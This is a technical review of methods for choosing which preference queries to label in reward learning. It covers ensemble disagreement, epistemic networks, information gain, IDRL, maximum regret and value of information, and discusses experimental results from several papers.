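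## Disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty

A random walk can sample the posterior when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but neural reward models have far more parameters. Even a small one, with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has more than 5,000 weights, so a Gaussian approximation to its posterior would need a covariance matrix with almost 30 million entries. A language model has hundreds of millions of weights or more. Researchers therefore obtain a set of plausible reward models with methods that need less computation, most often an ensemble.

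### Ways to sample a neural reward model

The members of an ensemble start from different random weights. They all learn to fit the labels, but they can still disagree about behaviour that no label covers. Training K members takes K times the computation and memory, so most ensembles are small, which makes their spread a noisy measurement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71 percent for five members. By the same formula, the error is 100 percent for three members and 10 percent for 201.

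Bootstrapping adds variety by training each member on its own resample of the labels, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37 percent of them on average. This step may not be necessary. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that different starting weights alone produced a diverse enough set of reward functions.

With language models, an option that needs less compute is to train only several small output networks, called heads, on top of one shared pretrained model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, includes such a design. Its training loss penalises the distance between each head's weights and their random starting values, which helps to keep the heads different where the labels don't determine the answer.

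Dropout needs only one trained network. At each training step it switches off a random subset of the network's units. If the random switching stays on when the network scores a query, each pass gives a slightly different prediction, and the algorithm treats the predictions from a few dozen passes as samples from the posterior. However, *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that this approximation can be very poor. With a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions need not shrink as labels accumulate, whereas a true posterior would narrow.

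*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends a different addition to a bootstrapped ensemble. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a network whose random starting weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the labels. Near the labelled inputs, the trainable network therefore cancels out the fixed one. Training doesn't enforce this far from those inputs, so the members keep disagreeing there. The ensemble still needs a separate training run for every member.

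Epistemic neural networks avoid most of that cost. They take an extra input z, a random vector that plays the same role as the choice of ensemble member. Osband and colleagues' version adds a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary large one:

f(x, z) = base(x) + epinet(features(x), z)

The features are internal activations of the large network. The epinet contains a fixed random part like the one just described. To sample 100 predictions, the algorithm runs the large network once and the epinet 100 times. The variation in the output across values of z indicates how much uncertainty more data could remove.

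Osband and colleagues judge such networks by their joint predictions, which cover several labels at once. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer A to B. If people are evenly split, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's, and two answers will match half the time. If everyone agrees and the model lacks data, two answers will always match. An ordinary network makes the same prediction in both cases. They prove that a model can predict single labels well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while a model with good joint predictions leads to nearly optimal ones. On ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks.

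In reward learning, the policy keeps producing behaviour unlike the reward model's training data, so performance on unfamiliar inputs matters too. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the epinet's joint predictions were still much better than those of ensembles when the test images came from a different distribution. These results are for images, but a 2026 Google DeepMind study used an epistemic network to choose comparisons for language models.

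*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* keeps an explicit Gaussian distribution, but over far fewer numbers. Its method first trains one network on eight labels, saves 200 snapshots of the weights during training, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights moved. Every later reward model is the trained network plus a combination of 200 such directions, so the distribution covers only 200 coefficients and its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter approximates the Bradley-Terry formula as linear around the current estimate and updates the distribution directly.

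Subspace inference doesn't need to revisit old labels, and drawing 100 reward models from the resulting Gaussian takes little compute. A run of 60 queries took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the time for an ensemble of five. A method that samples only the last layer's weights by random walk took 13 hours. But the performance of subspace inference was sensitive to all three noise settings, and a Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't represent two distinct groups of plausible reward functions.

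### Scores for disagreement

Let pᵢ be the probability, according to member i, that the person prefers A, and let p̄ be the mean over M members. An algorithm can rank queries by the entropy of the mean prediction, h(p̄), or by the variance of the predictions, (1/M) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)². Another option is the average KL divergence of each member from the mean. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and for a label with two possible values it is:

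KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / p̄) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p̄))

Splitting each logarithm of a ratio into a difference gives:

KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = −h(pᵢ) − pᵢ log₂ p̄ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − p̄)

Now average over the members. In the last two terms, pᵢ becomes p̄, and together they equal h(p̄). Therefore:

(1/M) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ)

The right-hand side estimates expected information gain, treating the ensemble members as samples from the posterior. An algorithm that ranks queries by average KL divergence, as Reddy and colleagues' does, is therefore maximising expected information gain.

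The other scores can rank queries differently. The table compares the scores for five ensembles of four members each. The last column gives the variance of the members' votes, where a vote records only which option a member prefers.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Variance | Variance of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
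| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 0.19, 0.19, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.469 | 0.078 | 0.0081 | 0 |

The entropy of the mean is 1 bit for both of the first two ensembles, although a label would be informative only for the second. Ranking comparisons by this entropy gives the same order as volume removal, so it also tends to favor noisy queries.

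Variance and information gain agree on those two cases but not on every pair. For small disagreements, the information gain is approximately the variance divided by 2 ln 2 × p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean prediction, so the same variance gives a higher information gain when the mean is close to 0 or 1. The ensemble with predictions of 0.19 and 0.01 has a lower variance than the one with 0.6 and 0.4 but more than twice the information gain.

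Counting votes discards much more information. Members that predict 0.51 and 0.49 get the same score as members that predict 0.9 and 0.1. If a fraction v of the members prefer A, the variance of the votes is v(1 − v), which with three members can only be 0 or 2/9. In a large pool, many queries will therefore tie for first place, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Shin and colleagues define disagreement by votes, as does the subspace study, so their results don't necessarily apply to the variance of the probabilities.

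In practice, the choice between variance and information gain may not matter much. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on text classification and on a synthetic problem, and the results were nearly indistinguishable. Ranking by the entropy of the mean did worse in both settings, which they attribute to its preference for ambiguous examples.

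### Early results in games and simulated robotics

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought ensemble disagreement into large-scale reward learning. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips from simulated robots or Atari games while the policy was still training. Three reward models, each fitted to a bootstrap sample of the labels, predicted the preferred clip in every candidate pair. The algorithm drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those with the highest variance across the predictions. About 700 human labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. Results on the Atari games, which took 5,500 labels, were more mixed.

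Christiano and colleagues tested their query selection rule by rerunning the experiments with randomly chosen pairs. They call the rule a crude approximation and leave the ideal criterion, value of information, to future work. They report that the rule performed worse than random selection in some tasks, while Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, count improvements in around three quarters of the tasks. The labels in these reruns came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so they contained almost no noise. The comparison therefore could not show whether selecting queries by disagreement avoids those that people answer at random.

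The same experiments showed that the source of the candidates clearly mattered. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The value of careful selection also depends on what labels cost. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage came to about $36, against $25 for computing, so the paper already reported diminishing returns from saving more labels, though expert judgement costs far more.

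### Disagreement against information gain on recorded data

Shin and colleagues asked which combination of posterior and score works best when the system can't act in its environment. Their algorithm chooses pairs of clips from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, learns a reward model from the labels, and trains a policy on the same recordings. They first checked whether the reward affected performance. In one dataset from a simulated running robot, a policy trained with the true reward scored 4,096, and one trained with a constant reward scored 3,984. A selection rule could make no visible difference on such a task, so they concentrated on five tasks where an uninformative reward clearly hurt performance.

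The table shows results averaged over three runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained with the true reward scores 100. The labels came from the true reward.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
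| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement is the best choice because it came first in three of five tasks and, they say, beat random queries in all five. But in their own results, random queries did best in the traffic task. Dropout did worse than random selection in nine of ten cases, so choosing queries by the spread of a poor posterior can evidently be worse than choosing them at random.

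The ranking of the two ensemble scores, information gain and disagreement, is less secure. In the kitchen tasks, information gain led by 158.8 to 105.0 on the ordinary average, but disagreement led by 138.5 to 102.8 on an average that gives less weight to outliers. Ensembles also did better than dropout with the policy-training algorithm used for the table, but worse with another common one.

In the running task, choosing queries by disagreement improved most on random selection when the algorithm started from 50 random labels. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements were informative, and that 100 were enough to train a good reward model without selecting queries. On a hopping task, increasing the ensemble from three members to seven raised the policy's score from 1,025 to 1,116 when queries were ranked by disagreement, but hardly changed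 it when they were ranked by information gain. This is consistent with three members' votes being a coarse measure of disagreement, although each figure again rests on three runs.

### Better selection or better learning

The subspace study compared five approximate posteriors on 12 simulated control tasks, each with 12 random seeds. Simulated users answered 60 queries, with roughly 5 to 15 percent of answers wrong. Alongside subspace inference, an ensemble and dropout, the authors tested the last-layer random walk and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights from the curvature of the loss. They tracked how well each reward model predicted held-out answers as labels accumulated, and computed how much information gain improved this measure over random selection:

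| Posterior | Improvement over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace inference | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With selected queries, subspace inference beat the ensemble by 0.05, but selection added only 0.01 to subspace inference's score. With random queries, it still did about 0.04 better than the ensemble did with selected ones. It got more out of each label, which helped more in these tasks than choosing queries well. The advantage remained when every method used five reward models, so it did not come only from subspace inference drawing 100 while the ensemble had five.

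Information gain was the only score for which all five methods did at least as well as random selection. Selecting queries by vote disagreement or the entropy of the mean did not improve subspace inference or last-layer sampling. Shin and colleagues preferred disagreement, but they evaluated trained policies, whereas these results measure how well the reward models predict answers. Policies trained on the subspace study's reward models performed similarly across all methods, despite the marked differences in prediction.

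### A negative result in language models

Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble selection would also reduce the number of labels needed for language models. The task was to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. They made each ensemble member by copying one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, replacing its final layer with a random one, and fine-tuning the whole network. To make the members differ more, they trained each one on a random half of the labels, with double weight on each label.

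Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing which comparisons to label. At each step, their algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from a training set of 92,858, chose one, and revealed its human label, until it had 4,096 labels. The first rule chose the comparison whose predicted answer was closest to 50:50, and the second chose the one with the highest variance across ensemble members. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose the item to which that member gave the highest reward. In five runs of each, none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection, either on Reddit posts or on news articles.

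Possible reasons were that the uncertainty estimates were bad, that the rules made poor use of good estimates, or that the comparisons were all about equally informative. To examine the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full set of human labels and used its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions, so they knew the aleatoric uncertainty in every answer exactly. If an ensemble's estimates were good, its members would disagree most on the comparisons where their average prediction was furthest from the truth.

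Variance across the ensemble predicted error only weakly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and rose to no more than 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at best about 13 percent of the variation in error. Larger models did modestly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference. Yet the average predictions were well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time. The total uncertainty was therefore about right, but disagreement was a poor measure of the part that more labels would remove.

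Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why selection failed. But a correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error still has some use. If both followed bell curves, picking the most disputed of 16 comparisons would yield one whose error was about 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.8 for a perfect estimate of error. Selection might therefore have helped, but too little to detect. A model of the same size trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with the human label only 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, so even an excellent selection rule could have shown only a small advantage.

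### Are the members too alike?

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each model stays close to its starting point, so models that share a starting point tend to make similar predictions. Gleave and Irving propose training several language models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining. They tested neither remedy, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

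Most of the shortfall in the correlation must come from something other than the small number of ensemble members. By Hahami and colleagues' formula, going from three members to 42 cuts the sampling error of the variance from 100 percent to about 22 percent, but the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.36. Shared mistakes are an obvious candidate. If every member gives A a 90 percent chance and the true figure is 10 percent, the error is large and the disagreement is zero, whichever score the algorithm uses. Hahami and colleagues cite 2024 work by Eisenstein and others, which found that members of reward model ensembles can share failure modes.

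Ensemble members that share a pretrained model still differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using the same preference data. The resulting reward functions differed by more than an added constant, which would have had no effect on their predictions about comparisons. This result doesn't show that the members disagree where they are wrong.

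The strongest evidence against the conjecture comes from work on text classification by Osband and colleagues, including Irving. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, and at each step chose the 4 most informative of 40 candidate examples. With an epinet, the model needed about half as many labels to match a baseline trained on all the data. Ensembles and dropout also saved a significant number of labels, but required more computation. All of these methods built on a single pretrained BERT, so disagreement can be useful even when models share a starting point.

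Osband and colleagues tuned each method's settings, including the size of the ensemble, which may account for some of the difference. The tasks also differ, since whether one sentence follows from another usually has a correct answer, while people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. Noise from such disagreement could have hidden the benefit of selection in Gleave and Irving's experiment even if the ensemble's members had been diverse.

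A test in the subspace study makes this alternative more plausible. The study repeated its control experiments with crowd-sourced human labels in place of simulated ones. With human labels, none of the five methods did better with selected queries than with random ones, including the ensemble, which had gained the most with simulated labels. The study trained small reward models from scratch for these tasks, so pretraining cannot be the reason. It attributes the result to differences in preference between annotators, which a single reward function cannot represent.

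*RewardUQ* found that, among the design choices it compared for language reward models, size and initialisation had the largest effect on a combined score for accuracy and justified confidence. It argues that most earlier studies, which began with a general-purpose pretrained model, would have done better with one already tuned for reward modelling. This advice is almost the opposite of Gleave and Irving's, because it keeps a single starting point for all the models and moves it closer to the task. But the combined score also rises when a reward model is simply more accurate, so a higher score doesn't show whether disagreement between the models has become a better guide to which comparison a person should label next.

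## Proxies that target the policy instead of the reward model

Estimating uncertainty well is of little use if the uncertainty doesn't affect what the system will do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps through a small maze, and more food is always better. It doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask for a rating of each. Because of the walls, only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs only the ratings of the apple and the corn to choose between them. With a method that tries to learn the whole reward function, the robot also asks for ratings of the cherry and the pear.

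### Information about the difference between two policies

The paper rejects the most direct remedy, which is to choose the query that reveals most about which policy is optimal. The algorithm would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable. It would also waste queries on telling apart policies that earn almost the same reward. The paper's own method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), instead chooses queries based on policies' returns, where a policy's return is its expected total reward.

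Each round begins with Thompson sampling. The algorithm draws several reward functions from the posterior, five by default, and runs reinforcement learning on each to find the policy that does best under it. These policies are the candidates. Write G(π) for the return of policy π, which is uncertain because the reward is uncertain. The algorithm picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:

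(π₁, π₂) = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′))

It then picks the query whose label y should reveal most about that difference:

q = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); y)

Here H is entropy and I is expected information gain. The algorithm puts the query to the person, updates the posterior and repeats. At the end it trains a policy on the posterior's average reward function.

A query can reduce uncertainty about two returns without reducing uncertainty about the difference between them. For example, a rating of the cherry would make the estimate of each return more precise but leave the difference as uncertain as before.

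With a Gaussian process as the reward model, both steps have exact solutions. A policy's return is the sum, over states, of the expected number of visits times the reward there. The difference between two returns is therefore a weighted sum of Gaussian rewards, which is itself Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance σ² is ½ log(2πeσ²), so it rises and falls with the variance. The first step then amounts to finding the pair with the largest Var[G(π₁) − G(π₂)], and the second to finding the query that leaves the smallest variance afterwards. By the standard rule for updating Gaussians, a label y removes:

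Cov(G(π₁) − G(π₂), y)² / Var(y)

This amount doesn't depend on which label the human gives, so the algorithm doesn't need to average over possible answers. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, the four rewards are independent with variance 1, and ratings are exact. The difference in return between the routes then has variance 2. Rating the apple removes 1 of this variance, rating the corn removes the other 1, and rating the cherry or the pear removes none.

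The exact solution requires labels that are linear in the reward, with Gaussian noise. Ratings meet this requirement but comparisons do not, so the paper treats the answer to a comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward. This replaces the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model with a straight line.

This proxy follows VOI more closely when ranking queries than when choosing the pair of policies to compare. Once the pair is fixed, ranking queries by the variance they remove gives the same order as one-step VOI for a choice between those two policies, because with Gaussian beliefs the value of an answer always increases with the variance it removes. When choosing the pair, however, the proxy can give equal scores to pairs with very different VOI. Suppose two pairs have equally uncertain differences, but the policies in one pair are level on current estimates, while in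 the other pair one policy leads by three standard deviations. The entropies are equal, yet learning the exact difference is worth about 0.4 standard deviations of return in the first case and 0.0004 in the second. Thompson sampling gives some protection, since each candidate was the best policy under at least one plausible reward function, but less when the candidates are out of date.

For larger tasks, the paper replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network trained on comparisons. It treats the network's last layer as a Bayesian logistic regression on the earlier layers' features and fits a Gaussian to the posterior over that layer's weights, so the variance formulas still apply. Training new policies from scratch for every query would take too long, so the algorithm maintains three candidate policies and keeps training them alongside the main one.

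### Results and computing costs

The clearest results come from two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of their behaviour according to the true reward. The table gives the regret after 20 queries, which is the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
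| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain about the reward did slightly worse than random selection because it spread its queries over the whole corridor. IDRL first chose clips from near the starting point, then from further along as the learned policy began to move. It did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall, which supports the claim that accuracy over the whole corridor was the wrong target.

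The table also shows that IDRL with full updates took about 40 hours, against 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of the advantage. IDRL therefore makes sense only where labels are scarcer than computing time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its policy only occasionally, but does so to let people label a whole batch of queries in parallel. Between updates it collects many pairs of trajectories without asking about any of them, then selects the most informative for labelling.

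IDRL's advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulation with a simple linear reward, it did only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward. The neural network version learned faster on average across eight standard simulated control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs per task. On individual tasks, it was clearly better at hopping, about equal at two-legged walking, and worse than random queries for a running robot. This version took about 80 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods. Part of the gain came from having more queries to choose from, because IDRL also drew clips from its candidate policies. The results date from 2021 and use simulated labels, and with only five runs per task, chance could have affected them considerably.

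### Asking about the costliest mistake

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting behaviour fell into a few clusters, because many different weights led to nearly the same driving. Learning the weights more precisely within such a cluster makes no noticeable difference to the driving.

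Their method looks for the worst mistake the robot could still make. Let P be the best path under weights w_P, and Q the best path under w_Q. The regret of P under w_Q is the cost of P to a person with weights w_Q, divided by the lowest cost such a person could have:

r(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c*(w_Q)

The algorithm adds the regret in both directions, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of w_P and w_Q, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest score. In practice it samples 200 weight vectors, finds the best path for each in advance, and searches the 40,000 possible pairs.

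Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in tests with simulated users, using ten queries and repeating each experiment 200 times. On the original driving task, the two methods produced equally good behaviour, though information gain estimated the weights better. With more features, three quarters of the maximum-regret runs had almost no error in behaviour after eight queries, while information gain made little progress after six. In a navigation task with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five queries. Neither method estimated those weights well, so the usual measure of success, the angle between the learned and true weights, would not have shown the advantage of maximum regret.

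Maximum regret also made the queries easier, although it has no explicit term for easiness. On the original driving task, the simulated users answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94, against 0.84 for information gain. The method picks pairs of paths in which each path would be a serious mistake for a user whose ideal is the other, and such paths are usually easy to tell apart.

Regret measures how much reward is at stake between two policies, but not how valuable an answer would be. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely and regret is measured as a difference in reward. In one query, choosing the wrong path loses 10 units of reward under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second. In another, it loses 4 under either. The first query scores higher on maximum regret because its losses sum to 10.1, compared with 8 for the second. But without an answer, the robot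 can limit its expected loss to 0.05 in the first query by taking the path that is at worst 0.1 below the best. In the second query, its expected loss is 2 whichever path it takes. A perfect answer is therefore worth 40 times as much in the second query.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* tested maximum regret and found that it performed worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. This implementation used differences in return instead of ratios, because a ratio makes no sense when rewards can be negative, and it used a different reward model. The original code was not public, so the cause of the discrepancy is unknown.

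### Expected value of information for a comparison

The direct alternative is to calculate VOI for a restricted set of decisions. For a robot in state s that can ask a person to choose between actions a₁ and a₂, the expected value of information is:

EVOI(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(y) × max E[Q(s, a) | y] − max E[Q(s, a)]

Each "max" is over the robot's actions, and Q(s, a) comes from the Q-functions that Myers and colleagues train in advance. Their printed formula takes the maximum inside the average over tasks. That would make every query worth zero, because the beliefs after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, equal the beliefs before it. The maximum has to be taken after averaging over tasks, as it is in the paper's rule for choosing an action.

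Myers and colleagues take the criterion from 2010 work by Viappiani and Boutilier on choosing sets of options to recommend and to ask about. If people choose without error and the system can adopt any option it shows, the best pair to offer someone is also an optimal query. The best pair is the one with the highest E[max(R(A), R(B))], the expected reward of whichever option the person prefers. After any query, the system adopts one option if it gets one answer and another option if it gets the other. If it offered those two options directly, the person would choose between them at least as well. No query can therefore beat the best offer, and the system can find an optimal query without working out a new policy for each possible answer. When people make errors in their answers, the argument no longer holds exactly.

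In a user study by Myers and colleagues, 22 people answered questions from a simulated car. The car asked an average of 8.2 questions when it used EVOI, 8.8 when it asked at random, and 10.3 when it asked wherever the value of its best action was most uncertain. Its speed differed from the person's preferred speed by 7.9 percent with EVOI, 11.3 percent with random questions, and 14.7 percent with the uncertainty rule.

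The car also repeated questions about 8.5 times per person under the uncertainty rule, but never under EVOI. This is probably because the value of a state can stay uncertain however the person answers, so the same question keeps qualifying. Participants rated the EVOI car above the random one on all five survey questions, but its lead over the uncertainty rule was statistically significant on only one, whether the car asked at important moments. The study did not test information gain about the reward, so it can't show whether EVOI improves on that stronger proxy.

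### Querying what the policy does now

Asking only about the policy's recent behaviour also ties queries to the policy, and it takes much less computation. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that carefully selected queries often do little better than random ones because they are mismatched with the current policy. Many algorithms draw queries from everything the policy has done since training began, and much of that comes from earlier policies that behaved quite differently.

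Hu and colleagues first used a task in which a point had to cross a square to reach a goal, with a budget of eight labels. They compared the places the current policy visited with the clips chosen for labelling. Both random selection and ensemble disagreement mostly picked clips from places the policy no longer visited. They then calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the queried behaviour in three simulated walking and running tasks. The likelihood was low when the algorithm chose queries from the whole store of trajectories and substantially higher when it used only recent ones.

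A simple bound supports the idea. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on average over the states and actions the current policy visits. If the algorithm's estimate of future reward adds an error of at most α, then its error in evaluating the policy is at most:

ε / (1 − γ) + α

The discount factor γ, which is below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The bound doesn't depend on errors in the reward model where the policy never goes. But it applies only to evaluating the current policy, and improvement means moving to a different one.

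The remedy takes about 20 lines of code. The algorithm picks clips at random from the last 10 or so trajectories, or up to 60 on the manipulation tasks. It also draws half of the policy's training data from these recent trajectories, and cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs to get more out of the label. The table compares the full method with PEBBLE, the standard algorithm it modifies, and with SURF, which adds guessed labels to PEBBLE. Both baselines selected queries by ensemble disagreement. Scores are averages over five runs with simulated labels.

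| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Recent queries, full method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Running ("cheetah") | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

The scores vary widely between runs, with standard deviations above 100 on several tasks, and they reflect all three changes together. When Hu and colleagues added only recent queries to PEBBLE, performance clearly improved on the three walking and running tasks used for the diagnosis, though they call combining these queries with recent training data indispensable. They obtained a similar advantage over PEBBLE on the cheetah task with 100 labels from two people.

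These experiments chose queries at random from the pool, so the gains came from a better pool. This agrees with the earlier finding by Christiano and colleagues that labels from the start of training taught only part of the task. It may also explain some disappointing results for selection rules, which have less to add if the current policy already supplies relevant and varied candidates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises this possibility for language models.

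However, recent behaviour is not always the most useful thing to ask about. If a food-collecting robot currently takes the apple route, queries about its recent behaviour would cover the cherry, which lies on both routes, but never the corn. Hu and colleagues tested whether wider queries help by drawing 20 or 50 percent of the queries from the whole store of past behaviour, and performance fell. But past behaviour is mostly worse than current behaviour, and the experiment did not test queries like IDRL's, which come from policies that might be better. Hu and colleagues also point out that the clips in a very small recent set tend to resemble one another, so comparing them reveals little.

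### Learning the reward only as far as it matters

IDRL, maximum regret and Hu and colleagues' method all concentrate labels on one environment, so the resulting reward model may transfer badly. The IDRL paper acknowledges its method might not be the best choice for learning a reward that generalises. In the food example, the robot never learns whether the person likes pears, so it has to start asking again if someone removes a wall.

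Wilde and colleagues' results show when this matters. They took a range of wrong weight vectors and measured how bad the resulting behaviour was in the training scenario and in new ones, where the other car started from a different position. The correlation between the two was 0.92 on the driving task and 0.80 on the version with more features, so good behaviour in one driving scenario tended to carry over to others. Errors in the weights correlated only weakly with behaviour in the new scenarios, at 0.28 and 0.27. In the navigation task, neither weight error nor training behaviour predicted behaviour on a new route, because each weight concerned one area of the map and the new route passed through different areas.

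Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer state which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies an alignment function f(w, w′), which is high when the reward functions with weights w and w′ are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Ideally a query would bring the learned reward into alignment with the true one, but nobody knows the true one. The method instead chooses the query after which two reward functions drawn from the posterior should agree best with each other:

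score(q) = Σ E[P(y | q, w) × P(y | q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(y | q)

The sum is over labels y, and the average E is over independent pairs w and w′ from the posterior before the query. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Label y multiplies the probability of each pair by P(y | q, w) × P(y | q, w′) / P(y | q)², and weighting by the probability of that label cancels one P(y | q). Because the pairs come from the posterior before the query, one set of samples works for every candidate query, as with expected information gain.

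In the earlier car example, let f be 1 when two hypotheses favour the same action and 0 otherwise. Two random hypotheses agree half the time, so f averages 0.5. A question about the radio leaves this average unchanged, while the question about the hurry, with answers that are right 80 percent of the time, raises it to 0.68. The same formula gives ordinary information gain if f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w.

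Ellis and colleagues tested three alignment functions:

- The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a chosen set of comparisons.
- The second uses the EPIC distance, a measure of difference between rewards that ignores changes known to leave the optimal policy the same.
- The third turns each reward function into probabilities over a set of trajectories, with higher probabilities for better trajectories, and compares those.

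For the first and third, the designer can take the comparisons or trajectories from the environment where the system will run. The person can then answer questions in one setting while the algorithm optimises for another.

One experiment learned where a simulated robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, using questions about one make of arm and evaluating the reward on another. A second learned a measure of writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum on Reddit and evaluated it on a philosophy forum. In both, and in an artificial task with 15 features, the new proxies beat information gain. However, they did not always do best on their own measures. On the Reddit task, the answer-prediction method did better than the trajectory method even on the trajectory method's measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing queries greedily may be the cause.

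These tests provide limited evidence about policies. Information gain had no access to the target environment, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of knowing where the reward will be used. More importantly, the experiments scored reward functions by alignment and did not train policies on them. Avoiding policy optimisation keeps the method's computation low, but the designer must guess which kind of agreement will produce good behaviour. The simulated answers also came from the response model that the algorithm assumed, and about 95 percent of them agreed with the true reward.

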